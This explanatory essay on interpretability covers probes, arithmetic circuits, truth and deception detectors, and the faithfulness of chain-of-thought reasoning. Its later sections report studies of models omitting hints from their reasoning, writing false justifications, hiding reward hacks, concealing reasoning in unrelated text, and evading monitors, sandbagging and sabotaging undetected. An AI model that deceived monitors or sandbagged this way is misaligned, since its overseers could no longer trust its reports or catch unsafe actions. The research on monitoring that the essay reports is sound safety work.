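A neuroscientist can record only a small part of the activity in Ada's brain and can seldom change any of it to see what follows. An engineer can record every activation in an artificial neural network, run the same input as often as she likes, and change a single number to see what effect this has. If observers failed to read reasoning off brains only because they had too little data, they should succeed with networks.

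Having all the data has helped engineers a great deal, but they still have to interpret it. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of mechanistic interpretability, that people decide how a network learns but not what it learns. Mechanistic interpretability is the field that tries to explain networks by their inner workings. Budding (2025), in *What Do Large Language Models Know?*, compares three ways in which a system might know a rule. A network that sorts pictures of cats and dogs may merely conform to a rule, and its answers may fit "pointy ears mean cat" just as well as "slit pupils mean cat". A traditional program may contain the rule explicitly, so that a programmer with the right background can find it in the code. The intermediate case is tacit knowledge, in which nothing inside the network states the rule but some internal structure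 guides its answers as the rule describes. Budding argues that language models can have tacit knowledge, and that finding it takes a good deal of interpretation.

Researchers use the word "feature" both for an internal state of a network and for what that state represents. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg et al., 2025) recommends distinguishing the two, calling the state the representation's "vehicle" and what it represents its "content". A full recording of a network includes every vehicle as a list of numbers, but someone still has to work out the contents.

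### Singular or plural

Millière and Buckner set out a series of tests for claims about content, using the example of a language model choosing between "is" and "are". After "The key to the cabinets", the verb should agree with "key", although "cabinets" is closer. The hypothesis is that some pattern of activations in the model represents whether the subject is singular or plural.

Researchers first test whether a layer's activations carry a particular piece of information, such as whether a sentence's subject is singular or plural. They record the activations for sentences where the answer is known, then train a probe, a simple classifier, to predict the answer from the activations. Suppose the layer has only two neurons, and the probe multiplies the first activation by 0.6 and the second by 0.8, adds the results, and treats a positive total as plural. If the activations are 5 and 10, the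 total is 3 + 8 = 11, so the probe predicts "plural". If the probe is usually right about sentences it was not trained on, the activations carry the information.

A model may not use information that can be decoded from its internal states, just as a brain may not use what a decoder finds. Millière and Buckner (2024), in *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models Part II*, compare this to throwing block letters into a pond. The pond does not represent the word the letters spell, even if someone can decode it from the ripples.

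The next test is therefore an intervention, in which researchers erase the information about number and leave the rest of the state unchanged. In the toy example, they subtract 11 × 0.6 from the first activation and 11 × 0.8 from the second, which leaves -1.6 and 1.2. The probe's total is then -0.96 + 0.96 = 0, which no longer distinguishes singular from plural. If a model that used to choose the right verbs now often chooses wrong ones, it was using the information. Karim Lasri and colleagues found such an effect in a real language model in 2022.

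These tests show that a state carries information and that the model uses it, but a state could pass both without ever being wrong. To count a state as wrong, researchers need a theory of what it is supposed to do. On a teleosemantic theory, a state gets its function from the network's training. Tracking whether a sentence's subject is singular or plural helps the model predict the next word, so this tracking becomes the function of some of its states. A "plural" state then misrepresents a singular subject.

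Researchers can then try to trace a mistake to its source. Suppose the model continues "The key to the cabinets" with "are". If the probe classifies the internal state as plural, they can push the state towards singular by subtracting twice as much as before, which gives -8.2 and -7.6 and a total of -11. If the model now writes "is", they have good evidence, though not proof, that a false internal state caused the error. If the probe had instead classified the original state as singular, the error probably arose in a later step. Similarly, a person can go wrong by reasoning well from a false belief or badly from a true one, and it is hard to tell which from behaviour alone.

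The weakest part of the procedure is the theory of function. People sometimes write "The key to the cabinets are", and a model trained to predict text does best if it predicts their mistakes as well as their correct sentences. So the state's function could be described as tracking the subject's number or as tracking which verb a writer is likely to use next. On the second description, "are" might be a successful prediction. Experiments can show which of the two the state tracks more closely, but not which it *ought* to track. The same problem arose over whether a frog's detector is for flies or for small dark things.

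### Two ways to add on a clock

Researchers have a clearer standard of correctness when they train a small network on arithmetic. In modular addition, numbers wrap around like the hours on a 12-hour clock, where 8 + 7 is 3.

In 2023 Neel Nanda and colleagues published a detailed study of a small network trained to add on a "clock" with 113 hours. The network saw about 30% of the 12,769 (113 × 113) possible sums in training. At first, like Ben, it learned the answers to the sums it had seen and got nearly all the others wrong. After much more training, it began to get the others right, a change researchers call grokking.

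Nanda and colleagues found that, in place of the memorised answers, the network had learned to place each number at a point on a circle and add the angles. On a 12-hour clock, for example, each hour is 30 degrees, so adding 8 and 7 means adding 240 degrees and 210 degrees. The total is 450 degrees, which is one full turn plus 90 degrees, or 3 o'clock.

A network has no protractor, so it works with coordinates. The cosine of an angle gives a point's height on the clock face, and the sine gives its distance to the right. Two standard formulas turn the coordinates of A and B into those of A + B:

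cos(A + B) = cos A × cos B - sin A × sin B

sin(A + B) = sin A × cos B + cos A × sin B

For 8, the cosine is -0.5 and the sine about -0.87, and for 7 they are the other way round. The formulas give a cosine of 0 and a sine of 1, the point at three o'clock. The real network used several circles at once, with the numbers spaced differently on each, and output the answer that fitted them best. To check their account, Nanda and colleagues removed the circular components they had identified, which ruined the network's performance. Removing the rest did no harm.

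Later in 2023 Ziqian Zhong and colleagues found that some networks trained on the same kind of task use another method. These networks average the two positions and double the angle. The point halfway between 8 and 7 is at 225 degrees, and twice 225 is 450, which again gives 3. Zhong and colleagues named the earlier method the Clock and this one the Pizza. They also found networks that did something more complicated.

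The Pizza method works less well when two numbers are far apart on the circle, because their midpoint is then closer to the centre, where its angle is harder to determine.

| Sum | Angle between the numbers | Midpoint's distance from the centre (the circle's radius is 1) |
|---|---|---|
| 8 + 7 | 30 degrees | 0.97 |
| 8 + 5 | 90 degrees | 0.71 |
| 8 + 3 | 150 degrees | 0.26 |
| 8 + 2 | 180 degrees | 0 |

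For 8 + 2 the midpoint is the centre, which has no angle, so the method gives no answer. Networks avoid this by using several circles, because numbers that are opposite on one are not opposite on another. But a Pizza network, unlike a Clock network, should still favour its answer less strongly when the numbers are far apart, and Zhong and colleagues used this difference to help distinguish the two. Even if two networks give the same 12,769 answers, researchers can use their internal states and how strongly they favour each answer to show that they work differently.

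Researchers now disagree about whether the methods are really distinct. In 2025 Gabriela Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues examined whole groups of neurons together and argued that both kinds of network form internal representations of the same shape and carry out the same algorithm. As with the small networks that had thousands of readings, part of the disagreement is about how coarsely to describe what the neurons do. Circles also appear in larger networks. That year, Subhash Kantamneni and Max Tegmark reported that three medium-sized language models represent numbers on a helix, which combines circles with a straight line, and add by turning it, much as the Clock does.

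These networks come closer to Ada than to Ben, because their answers depend on a procedure that works for sums they have never seen. Millière and Buckner describe Nicholas Shea's distinction between two kinds of computation. Some computations depend on their particular contents, such as completing "Curiosity killed the", while others apply the same procedure whatever the contents are. Adding angles is of the second kind, at least within arithmetic. But Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum would not count it as a bare inference, because a point on a circle lacks the structure of a sentence.

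Kripke's sceptic has a weaker case here than with Ada, because a researcher can test the network on every sum it can receive. But the researchers know that the network adds because they set the task. A circle of 12 points fits the notes of the chromatic scale as well as the hours of a clock, and the network would shift a tune up seven semitones the same way it adds seven hours.

### How Claude added 36 and 59

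In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic traced how the company's model Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. They built a more readable substitute for parts of the model, used it to map which internal features influenced which, and tested such maps by changing features in the original model.

They found two paths working in parallel. One estimated the answer by adding "about 36" and "about 60". The other computed the last digit, using the fact that a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 must end in 5. If the first path narrows the answer to ten consecutive numbers, say 88 to 97, only 95 ends in 5. The model answered 95.

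When asked how it had got the answer, the model wrote that it had added 6 and 9 to make 15, carried the 1, and added the tens. This is Ada's method, and it gives the right answer, but Lindsey and colleagues found no sign that the model had used it. They suggested that the model learns to explain sums by imitating explanations people have written, but has to learn its own way of doing them. *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues, 2026) compares such cases to people giving fictitious accounts of their own mental processes.

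The two-path method is sound as long as the estimate is close enough to leave only one candidate with the right last digit. If the estimate is too vague, we would expect the model to be wrong by exactly ten, as Ada would be if she forgot to carry, so even a mistake might not show which method produced it. The internal evidence is a much better guide to the method than the model's answer or its explanation, but Lindsey and colleagues said that their technique gave a satisfying account for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

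### Looking for truth inside a model

If researchers can find a state that represents "plural", perhaps they can also find one that represents "true". They could then check whether a model had output a statement that it internally classified as false. Several groups trained probes to detect such a state, using activations recorded while a model processed true and false sentences. The probes did well on new sentences of the same kind.

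In *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models* (2023), Ben Levinstein and Daniel Herrmann tested such probes on negated sentences. A probe trained on sentences like "Paris is in France" did worse than chance on sentences like "Paris is not in France", which suggests a systematic error rather than random guessing. The probe could make such an error if it had learned whether the words in a sentence usually go together. "Paris" and "France" do, with or without a "not", so it would classify "Paris is not in France" as true and "Paris is not in Japan" as false.

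Levinstein and Herrmann also examined a method that does not need sentences labelled true or false. Collin Burns and colleagues had proposed looking for a feature that, as truth should, gives a sentence and its negation probabilities that add up to 1. If the method worked, it would come close to reading truth directly from a network. But many other properties pass the same test. For example, if a sentence is commonly believed, its negation usually is not. The test also cannot show which sentence in a pair is true, because the probabilities would still add up to 1 if "true" and "false" were swapped throughout. Someone therefore has to supply at least one sentence that they know to be true.

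The failure on negations now has a plausible explanation and a partial remedy. In *Truth is Universal* (2024), Lennart Bürger and colleagues found two signals in the activations of several language models. One separates true sentences from false ones in general. The other also separates them, but it reverses when the sentence contains "not". The table shows what happens to a probe that gives the second signal twice as much weight as the first, when both signals have a strength of 1.

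| Sentence | General signal | Signal that "not" reverses | Probe's total | Probe's verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paris is in France | 1 | 1 | 3 | True |
| Paris is in Japan | -1 | -1 | -3 | False |
| Paris is not in Japan | 1 | -1 | -1 | False |
| Paris is not in France | -1 | 1 | 1 | True |

The probe is right about both affirmative sentences and wrong about both negated ones. Training on affirmative sentences alone cannot correct the probe, because the two signals agree on every affirmative sentence. Once Bürger and colleagues included negated sentences in training, they could separate the signals, and their classifier was right about 94% of simple statements.

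Other probes are trained to detect deception. In 2025 Nicholas Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues reported one that caught at least 95% of a large model's deceptive answers in their tests, while wrongly flagging 1% of ordinary conversations. They still judged it too unreliable to be a robust defence. Neither result shows that a probe has found what a model believes. People label the training sentences according to what they believe is true, so a probe may learn to detect what an informed person would say. To distinguish this from detecting truth, researchers would need sentences that informed people get wrong, which would be hard to label.

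### Four conditions for a belief

Herrmann and Levinstein (2024) proposed four conditions that an internal state should meet before anyone treats it as something like a belief. Millière and Buckner summarise them as accuracy, coherence, uniformity and use.

Accuracy means that the state tracks truth reasonably well. Coherence requires a state that marks 17 + 25 = 42 as true to mark 17 + 25 = 43 as false. Uniformity requires one decoding method to work across subjects, so that researchers do not need one probe for sums and another for capital cities. Use means that the model relies on the state to produce its answers, which researchers can test by intervening on the state. The probes that failed on negations show why accuracy on a single set of sentences is not enough. Herrmann and Levinstein argued that the methods available in 2024 did not meet the full standard.

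Since people have plenty of false beliefs, the accuracy requirement makes sense only if it applies to the whole set of states and not to each one, as Davidson's principle of charity does. If supposed belief states had no tendency to match the facts, researchers would have little reason to call them beliefs. Uniformity is easier to question. A brain might store beliefs about faces and sums in quite different ways, and we would still call both beliefs. It may be better to treat uniformity as protection against probes that exploit a quirk of one set of sentences.

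An experiment that Budding describes resembles Dennett's story of the surgeon who writes a sentence about an imaginary brother into Tom's brain. Kevin Meng and colleagues located what seemed to be a model's record of where the Eiffel Tower is and changed it, in Budding's example from Paris to Berlin. The model then wrote that someone walking to the tower would pass the Brandenburg Gate. The edit achieved more than Dennett's surgeon did, because Tom could say nothing more about the brother. But Roi Cohen and colleagues found in 2023 that methods of this kind often fail to update other facts that follow from the new one. By the standard of coherence, the edited model has less than a full belief that the tower is in Berlin.

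Degrees of belief are even harder to measure. Millière and Buckner report Keeling and Street's argument that three methods of measuring them all have problems. A model's stated confidence varies because text generation is partly random. If researchers ask the same question many times and count the answers, the count depends on settings that the user controls. The third method, which looks more promising, uses the probabilities that a model gives to possible next words, but these are not probabilities that a claim is true. A model might divide its probability among "rain", "showers" and "wet", and someone would have to decide how much of this counts as confidence that it will rain.

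### States that a model can put into words

A method from Anthropic uses the model's own vocabulary instead of labelled examples. Gurnee and colleagues (2026) used it in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* to look for internal states that a model could put into words, whether or not it does. A companion article, Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), compares these states with the small part of our brain activity that we can describe, such as a plan for a shopping trip, rather than the activity that keeps us upright.

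The method, called the Jacobian lens, starts by measuring how a tiny change in the activations at one layer would change the activations at the last layer, either immediately or later in the text. A table of such effects is called a Jacobian. Averaging over a thousand prompts gives one table, *J*, for each layer. If *h* is the model's state at that layer and *u* is the set of weights that the model uses to score a certain word at the end, the word's score is roughly

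*u* × *J* × *h*

The words with the highest scores are those that the state would, on average, make the model more likely to say.

Gurnee and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 the beginning of a sentence about the number of legs on the animal that spins webs. "Spider" appeared in the lens at the middle layers, although it was in neither the prompt nor the answer. When they swapped the "spider" component for the "ant" component, the model's answer changed from 8 to 6. Across 50 prompts with a similar unspoken step, the swap produced the intended answer in 70% of trials with Sonnet 4.5 and 54% with the smaller Haiku 4.5.

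The "spider" component might already have contained a trace of "8", so Gurnee and colleagues also swapped the answers directly. Swapping the unspoken step took effect about 17% earlier in the network, which suggests that the model identified the animal first and then used it to find the number of legs. Claude Opus 4.5 was also given "( 4 + 17 ) * 2 + 7 =". The lens showed 21 rising to the top, then 42, then 49, the order in which a person would calculate them. Copying activations between runs confirmed that the model relied on these values at about the same depths.

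An internal state can affect how a model does one task but not another. When the model read a Spanish passage, "Spanish" appeared in the lens whatever the next task was. Gurnee and colleagues replaced it with "French". The model then answered "French" when asked to name the language, and chose Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez when asked for a famous author in that language. But it still continued the passage in fluent Spanish. Researchers who tested only the continuation would have concluded that the state did nothing. Researchers who claim that a model uses some piece of information therefore need to specify what the model uses it for.

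The lens works less well with some other concepts. Gurnee and colleagues swapped countries, months, animals and number words in prompts that asked various questions about them, and got the intended answer in only 76 of 192 trials. The success rate was lowest for number words. Either the model calculates with small numbers in a way the lens misses, or the lens has the wrong directions for them. The lens also finds only concepts that correspond to a single token, though Gurnee and colleagues describe possible extensions.

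Nanda, who now leads a team at Google DeepMind, replicated the main results on a different company's model, Qwen 3.6 27B. In a commentary published alongside one by Dehaene and colleagues, he accepts that models have a kind of working memory for intermediate steps, but expects the lens to miss some concepts and produce many false positives. He thinks the lens will be most useful for suggesting hypotheses. In another commentary, Patrick Butlin and colleagues find the evidence inconclusive on whether these states form a "global workspace" like the one some neuroscientists associate with consciousness, but the spider experiment does not depend on whether they do.

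Researchers can use the Jacobian lens without labelling a set of sentences as being about spiders, but they must know what "spider" means to understand the results. If a model were trained on a language that nobody could read, the lens would produce lists of unreadable words. Researchers could still swap one word for another and see which of the model's outputs changed, but they would be in much the same position as Quine's translator.

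### Thoughts, or degrees of understanding

A list of the concepts active in a model doesn't show how the model relates them. "Ada", "Ben" and "taller" might all be active both when a model represents that Ada is taller than Ben and when it represents that Ben is taller than Ada. In *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2025), David Chalmers argues that researchers should aim to find whole propositions and a system's attitudes to them, such as believing that it is hot outside or wanting it to be cooler. The central challenge, which he calls thought logging, is to build a system that records all of an AI system's relevant attitudes over time. By attitudes he means states that work enough like beliefs and desires to explain what the system does, even if they differ from human ones in other respects. Researchers could therefore start without first settling whether the system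 has a mind.

Researchers have made some progress on how concepts combine. Millière and Buckner describe work by Feng and Steinhardt, who found that language models tag a thing and its properties with a shared internal marker. A method that could read these markers might distinguish "Ada has the umbrella and Ben has the keys" from "Ada has the keys and Ben has the umbrella". But it would not show whether the model believed the sentence, doubted it or was just repeating it.

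A more serious objection is that models may have few stable attitudes to log, as the chatbot's changing answers about Oslo's weather suggested. Simon Goldstein and Levinstein accept that language models have internal representations, but doubt that these amount to beliefs and desires in the ordinary sense. Chalmers can answer that this is a question for experiments, and that a log full of short-lived attitudes would itself be informative. An externalist will add that the log would need information about a model's surroundings, since internal states alone would not distinguish a model trained on Earth from one trained on Twin Earth.

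Beckmann and Queloz ask instead how much a model understands. They take understanding something to mean grasping how its parts are connected, and they distinguish three levels of understanding. At the level of concepts, a model links different appearances of one thing. Their main example is a feature in Claude 3 Sonnet that responded to mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages and to pictures of it. Its strongest responses were all to that bridge. When researchers turned the feature up to ten times its normal maximum and asked the model about its physical form, the model replied that it was the Golden Gate Bridge.

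At the next level, a model connects concepts into facts and tracks changes. Othello-GPT, a network that learned the board game Othello from lists of moves alone, is a clear small example of such tracking. Probes could recover the positions of the pieces from its activations. When researchers changed its internal record of one square, the network predicted moves that were legal on the altered board. At the highest level, a model replaces many separate facts with a principle that unites them. The network that learned modular addition seems to have done this when it stopped relying on memorised sums.

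A sceptic can object that anything trained to predict text will develop internal states that match patterns in the world, because such states help it compress the data. On this view, matching the bridge would not make a state *about* the bridge. Beckmann and Queloz answer that the feature also affects what the model does, and that training may give it a function, so that activating it for something else is an error. This answer depends on the same theory of function as the test for singular and plural.

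Philosophers who accept the Taking Condition will think that even the highest level leaves something out. The modular addition network contains a compact connection between thousands of sums, but nothing in the experiments suggests that it takes the positions on its circles to be a *reason* for its answer. Beckmann and Queloz can say that their account describes what understanding requires of a mechanism, not what it is like to see a reason. That makes the account easier to test, but it also means a network could reach the highest level without being able to do what Ada does when asked why she carried the ten.

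The levels also describe mechanisms rather than whole models, since Beckmann and Queloz expect sophisticated mechanisms to work alongside crude ones. Later research on Othello-GPT supports this. Much of its record of the board seems to come from a large collection of local rules, some of which conflict. Millière and Buckner report a similar mixture in how language models judge syllogisms. Geonhee Kim and colleagues found a general mechanism that works whatever the argument is about, but the model's knowledge of the world can override it when the conclusion is unbelievable, as belief does in people. Suppose such a model rejects a valid argument whose conclusion is that no poisons are harmful. One of Chalmers's logs might record its belief that poisons are harmful, and Beckmann and Queloz's approach would pick out the general mechanism for syllogisms. A researcher would need to know about both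 the belief and the mechanism to explain the mistake.

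## Whether a model's written reasoning shows how it reached its answer

Few people who use a language model can examine its activations, but many can read its chain of thought, the working it writes before it answers. This text looks like a report of thinking, but it is also behaviour, like the figures Ada writes on paper, so an observer cannot assume that it reports anything. *CoT Is Not Explainability* (2025) examined a sample of 1,000 recent papers that used chains of thought, counted 244 that treated the chains as a way to interpret a model, and argued that this is a mistake.

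People who ask whether they can trust a chain of thought may be asking whether its steps are valid, whether different steps would have led to a different answer, or whether the text is faithful, meaning that it reports the factors and steps that produced the answer.

Suppose three models have to add 17 and 25, and two of the prompts contain a note that gives the answer as 43.

| Chain of thought | What happened | Valid? | Does the answer depend on it? | Faithful? |
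|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 + 5 = 12, carry 1. 1 + 1 + 2 = 4. So 42. | The model had memorised 42 and would have answered 42 after any text | Yes | No | No |
| 7 + 5 = 13, carry 1. 1 + 1 + 2 = 4. So 43. | The note led the model to write 13, and the model took its answer from the text | No | Yes | No |
| The note gives 43. So 43. | The model copied the note and would have done so without writing anything first | No | No | Yes |

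Each question needs its own test. Anyone who knows arithmetic can check whether the steps are valid, and so can a proof checker if they are formal. To test whether the answer depends on the text, a researcher changes the text and lets the model continue. If she replaces the 13 with 12, the model that took its answer from the text should now answer 42. To test faithfulness, she needs separate evidence of what produced the answer. Lindsey and colleagues found such evidence inside Claude, which added 36 and 59 by one method but described another.

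In 2023 Tamera Lanham and colleagues tested how much Claude models' answers depended on their chains of thought by cutting the chains short, inserting mistakes and paraphrasing them. The effect on the answers varied greatly from task to task, and a medium-sized model depended on its written reasoning more than smaller and larger ones did. The larger models were not necessarily less honest, because a model that can answer a question without written reasoning will give the same answer when that reasoning is corrupted. *Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness as Disguised Accuracy*, a 2024 re-examination, argues that the measure partly reflects how accurate a model is.

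### The hint experiment

Researchers who cannot see inside a model can still identify one cause of its answer by adding that cause themselves. Miles Turpin and colleagues did this in 2023. According to *the case for CoT unfaithfulness is overstated*, they compared similar prompts that differed in a feature that changed the models' answers, and the chains of thought did not mention the feature.

Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic developed the best-known version in 2025. It works like this:

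1. The researchers ask a multiple-choice question and record the model's answer, say B.
2. They ask the same question again with a hint that favours another option, such as a remark that a Stanford professor thinks the answer is C.
3. If the model now answers C, they count the hint as having influenced it. They set aside the runs in which it does not switch to C.
4. They check whether the chain of thought in the second run mentions the hint as a reason for the answer.

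The faithfulness rate is the share of influenced answers whose text passes the last check. It averaged 25% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% for DeepSeek-R1, an open model from a Chinese company. Texts that left out the hint tended to be longer than those that mentioned it, so lack of space does not explain the omissions. The researchers also trained models by rewarding wrong answers that followed the hints. The models learned to follow the hints but mentioned doing so less than 2% of the time. Exame's *IA escreve justificativas falsas para as próprias respostas* (2026) reports that the models often wrote false justifications for the wrong answers instead.

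In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) ran a similar experiment on 12 models with public weights. He asked each model 498 questions and used several kinds of hint. One was a claim in the prompt that the model had chosen a certain answer in an earlier conversation, and another was a claim that someone had obtained the answer by breaking into a database. When the hint was in words, the models switched to the suggested answer about a third of the time, which gave Young 10,276 cases to judge.

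He judged them in two ways. In one, he asked another model, Claude Sonnet 4, whether each chain of thought relied on the hint. In the other, a program searched for telltale words such as "professor", and a panel of three models judged the texts that contained none. The table gives the faithfulness rates for seven of the 12 models.

| Model | Judged by word search and panel | Judged by Claude Sonnet 4 |
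|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 98.9% | 68.3% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale | 97.6% | 89.9% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 94.8% | 74.8% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 94.7% | 84.9% |
| OLMo-3.1-32B-Think | 71.9% | 81.0% |
| QwQ-32B | 66.5% | 56.3% |
| Seed-1.6-Flash | 37.1% | 39.7% |

Qwen3.5-27B ranks first of the 12 models by one method and seventh by the other. The two methods' results differed most for the Stanford professor, with overall rates of 97.3% and 53.9%. This is probably because a model can write that the professor favours C, say it will work the problem out itself, and then argue for C. The word search counts this text as faithful, but a judge looking for reliance on the professor may not.

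Young's figure for DeepSeek-R1, 74.8%, is almost twice Chen's 39%. He suggests that his hints were more explicit, that his judge applied a broader standard, and that the model may have changed between the two studies. Neither figure is a general measure of DeepSeek-R1's faithfulness, because each depends on the hints and the judge used.

How often the models mentioned relying on a hint also depended on the kind of hint. By Sonnet's judgement, they did so 79.4% of the time for stolen answers, but only 35.5% of the time for answers they had supposedly given before. A reader who sees only the final answer learns much less than one who sees the working. Young found words connected with the hint in about 87.5% of the chains of thought but only about 28.6% of the final answers. He describes this as suppression, though a short answer naturally leaves out most of the reasoning before it.

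### Influence without mention

Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, object that a text can be faithful without mentioning the hint. Suppose the professor's opinion leads a model to recall three facts that favour C. It writes them down, weighs them and answers C, but would answer B if a researcher deleted them. The text therefore contains the steps that produced the answer, even though it doesn't explain why the model thought of those facts. Exame reports that, for some models, more than half of the explanations that failed the hint test counted as faithful on other measures.

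Their objection is right about the steps. But faithfulness, as defined here, also covers the factors that produced an answer, and the written reasoning leaves out the most important one. This doesn't matter if the reader only wants to know whether the three facts support C, but it does if she wants to know whether the model would have given the same answer without the professor, or whether it looked for facts to support a conclusion somebody wanted.

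### Mazes solved with the wrong working

Researchers can rarely check whether a long chain of thought in ordinary English is valid, because its sentences can be read in several ways. In *Beyond Semantics*, Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues (2025) avoided this problem by training small models to find paths through mazes and write out their working in a form that a program could check line by line.

The working came from A*, a standard search method. A* scores each cell by adding the number of steps taken to reach it from the start to the distance left to the goal if there were no walls, then explores the cell with the lowest score next. For example, a cell four steps from the start, and three columns and two rows from the goal, scores 4 + 3 + 2 = 9. A trace records each cell that A* adds to its list of cells to explore and each cell it finishes exploring. The checker rejects a trace that enters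 a wall, jumps between cells that do not touch, or leads to a different path from the one the model gives as its answer.

A model trained only on mazes and their solutions solved 10% of new mazes. When the training data also included correct reasoning traces, the model solved 79.9%, and 97.7% of those solutions came with a valid trace. Valmeekam and colleagues then shuffled the training data so that each maze came with the trace for a different maze. The model trained on this data never wrote a valid trace for the maze it was given, yet it solved 83.3%. The difference was larger for a kind of maze that could contain loops, where models trained on correct traces solved 56.2% and models trained on swapped traces solved 89.1%.

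Reinforcement learning, which strengthens whatever behaviour leads to a reward, did not reliably improve the traces either. After this further training, the model that had learned from correct traces solved 89.1% of the mazes with loops, up from 56.2%, but the share of its solutions with a valid trace fell from 81.1% to 43.4%.

The checker marks a trace invalid if it contains even one bad line. A trace can run to thousands of tokens, so an invalid one may still be mostly sound. The swapped traces, however, describe a different maze altogether. Something about writing them helped, since the model trained on solutions alone did so badly, but it cannot have been the information they appeared to give about the maze.

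These models had about 380 million weights and had learned nothing except mazes. Large language models learn from text in which words usually bear on the subject, and nobody trains them mainly on written reasoning for the wrong problem. Valmeekam and colleagues got largely consistent results when they gave the same three kinds of training to Qwen3 8B, a language model that had already learned from ordinary text. This extends the evidence to a language model, but one with 8 billion weights is still small, and the researchers still chose the task. The experiments show that an improvement in answers is not evidence of valid reasoning, but they don't show that a large model's written reasoning is irrelevant to its answers. The first finding should apply to large models too, because developers often reward them for right answers without rewarding the steps.

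### When a model has to write things down

A language model produces each token in one pass through a fixed number of layers. In a single pass it can do many operations at the same time, such as adding many numbers in pairs and then adding the totals in pairs, but only a limited number one after another. If it has to follow a long computer program in which every line uses the result of the line before, and there is no shortcut, it will run out of layers. But if it writes each result down, the next pass can start from there. As Millière and Buckner explain, this is why writing out steps lets models solve serial problems that they cannot solve in a single pass.

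Tokens that carry no results give a model more room for parallel work, which may be part of why irrelevant traces helped with the mazes, but they don't pass results from one step to the next. When a task needs a long series of steps, the text has to carry the results, so changing one of them should change the answer.

METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, argues in *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite “Unfaithfulness”* (2025) that chains of thought are worth reading because models use them as a scratchpad for memory and planning. It recommends treating the text this way, not as an account of how the model thought. METR considers faithfulness in all situations a very high bar, and argues that developers may not need it to monitor their models. The paper also describes work at Google DeepMind by Scott Emmons and colleagues, who found chains of thought more faithful when the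 model needed them to complete the task.

This helps to explain the low rates in the hint experiment. A model can follow a hint that the answer is C without any working, so it has no need to write about the hint. Breaking into a computer system without being noticed takes planning, and a model that has to plan in writing will probably leave evidence. But it could write the plan in a form that people cannot follow. Young cites work by Fabien Roger and Ryan Greenblatt showing that models can hide reasoning in text that seems to be about something else. The argument also applies only to tasks that are too long for a single pass, and models can do longer tasks in a single pass as they improve.

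### What developers reported in 2026

Developers mostly ask about monitorability, which OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) defines as how reliably a monitor can detect mistakes or unsafe behaviour from a model's reasoning and actions. A monitor is usually another model. Written reasoning can leave out most of what produced an answer and still help a monitor, as long as it reveals any plan to cheat.

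In March 2026, OpenAI described its models' reasoning as generally interpretable and easy to monitor. Six months later it released GPT-6 Astra, and OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reported that Astra was harder to monitor than the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra was less likely to put incriminating information in its chain of thought. When testers pushed it to evade monitors, it could deliberately do badly on an evaluation without being detected, and it sometimes carried out sabotage undetected. OpenAI added that these findings came largely from tests in which it had told the model to evade monitoring. It also reported that Astra broke fewer rules than Sol overall, and that it had seen no sign of reasoning hidden in unrelated text.

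OpenAI also tests how well a model can follow instructions to change its chain of thought, such as by leaving something out. A model that can do this on request might also do it unasked. For chains of 750 to 1,250 tokens, Financial Express' *AI can explain how it ‘thinks’* reports a success rate of 60.9% for Astra, 16.1% for Sol and 1.7% for GPT-5.5 Thinking. In some successful simulated attacks, Astra used its tools without writing any chain of thought. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes OpenAI as reporting that a later version was better than GPT-6 Astra at evading chain-of-thought monitoring in some tests.

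Part of the reason is that newer models need to write less. In *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, Pachocki and colleagues at OpenAI (2026) found that models that predict text better can reason better without written steps, and that some design changes have the same effect. They expect more intelligent models to be harder to monitor through their text, though they call their two measures imperfect. According to IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*, Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief scientist, also acknowledged that stronger models can do more reasoning without showing it. He still thinks better monitors could catch particular kinds of misconduct.

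One such design change is the looped transformer, which sends its activations through the same layers several times before it writes a token. A network with 60 layers that uses them four times can carry out up to 240 steps in a row without writing anything. Fortune (2026) reports that Astra uses this design. The experts it interviewed were less worried about Astra than about other companies taking the technique further, until nobody could follow a model's reasoning.

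Training can also teach a model to leave things out of its written reasoning. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes a report in which Google examined a small training run that had put pressure on the chain of thought as well as the answer. The model sometimes reward hacked, meaning it earned the reward through a loophole without doing the task properly. Its text did not mention about 11.2% of these hacks at the start of training and about 36.4% at the end. Hacking also seemed to become more common. In a comparable run without this pressure, the model kept mentioning hacks about as often as before.

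So far, reading a model's written reasoning helps monitors in many cases. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* found that it can be far more effective than watching only a model's actions and outputs. But the reasoning can also mislead. Exame describes a test by the UK's AI Security Institute in which GPT-6.2 Astra checked records of GPT-6 Astra's actions for violations. It missed 19% of the violations when it saw only the actions, and 51% when it could also read the full chain of thought. OpenAI's report on the test doesn't give the number of records, so the size of the effect is uncertain. The report also doesn't explain the difference, but a plausible justification may have persuaded the monitor, as it might persuade a person.

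*Monitorability Is Trainable* (Bakker and Anwar, 2026) proposes a remedy in which a model is rewarded when its chain of thought helps a reader predict its answer. The method improved monitoring of three models whose chains of thought other training had made less useful. The reward would not by itself guarantee faithfulness, because a false justification for answer C also helps a reader predict that the model will choose C.

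### What people know about their own reasons

People also leave out what influenced them when they explain their reasoning. "Telling More Than We Can Know", a 1977 paper by Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson, collects evidence for this. It discusses a 1931 study by Norman Maier that is very like the hint experiment. People had to tie together two cords that hung from a ceiling, too far apart to hold one and reach the other. When someone was stuck, Maier walked past and set a cord swinging, apparently by accident. Most people soon tied a weight to one cord and swung it like a pendulum. When Maier asked how they had thought of it, fewer than a third mentioned the swinging cord.

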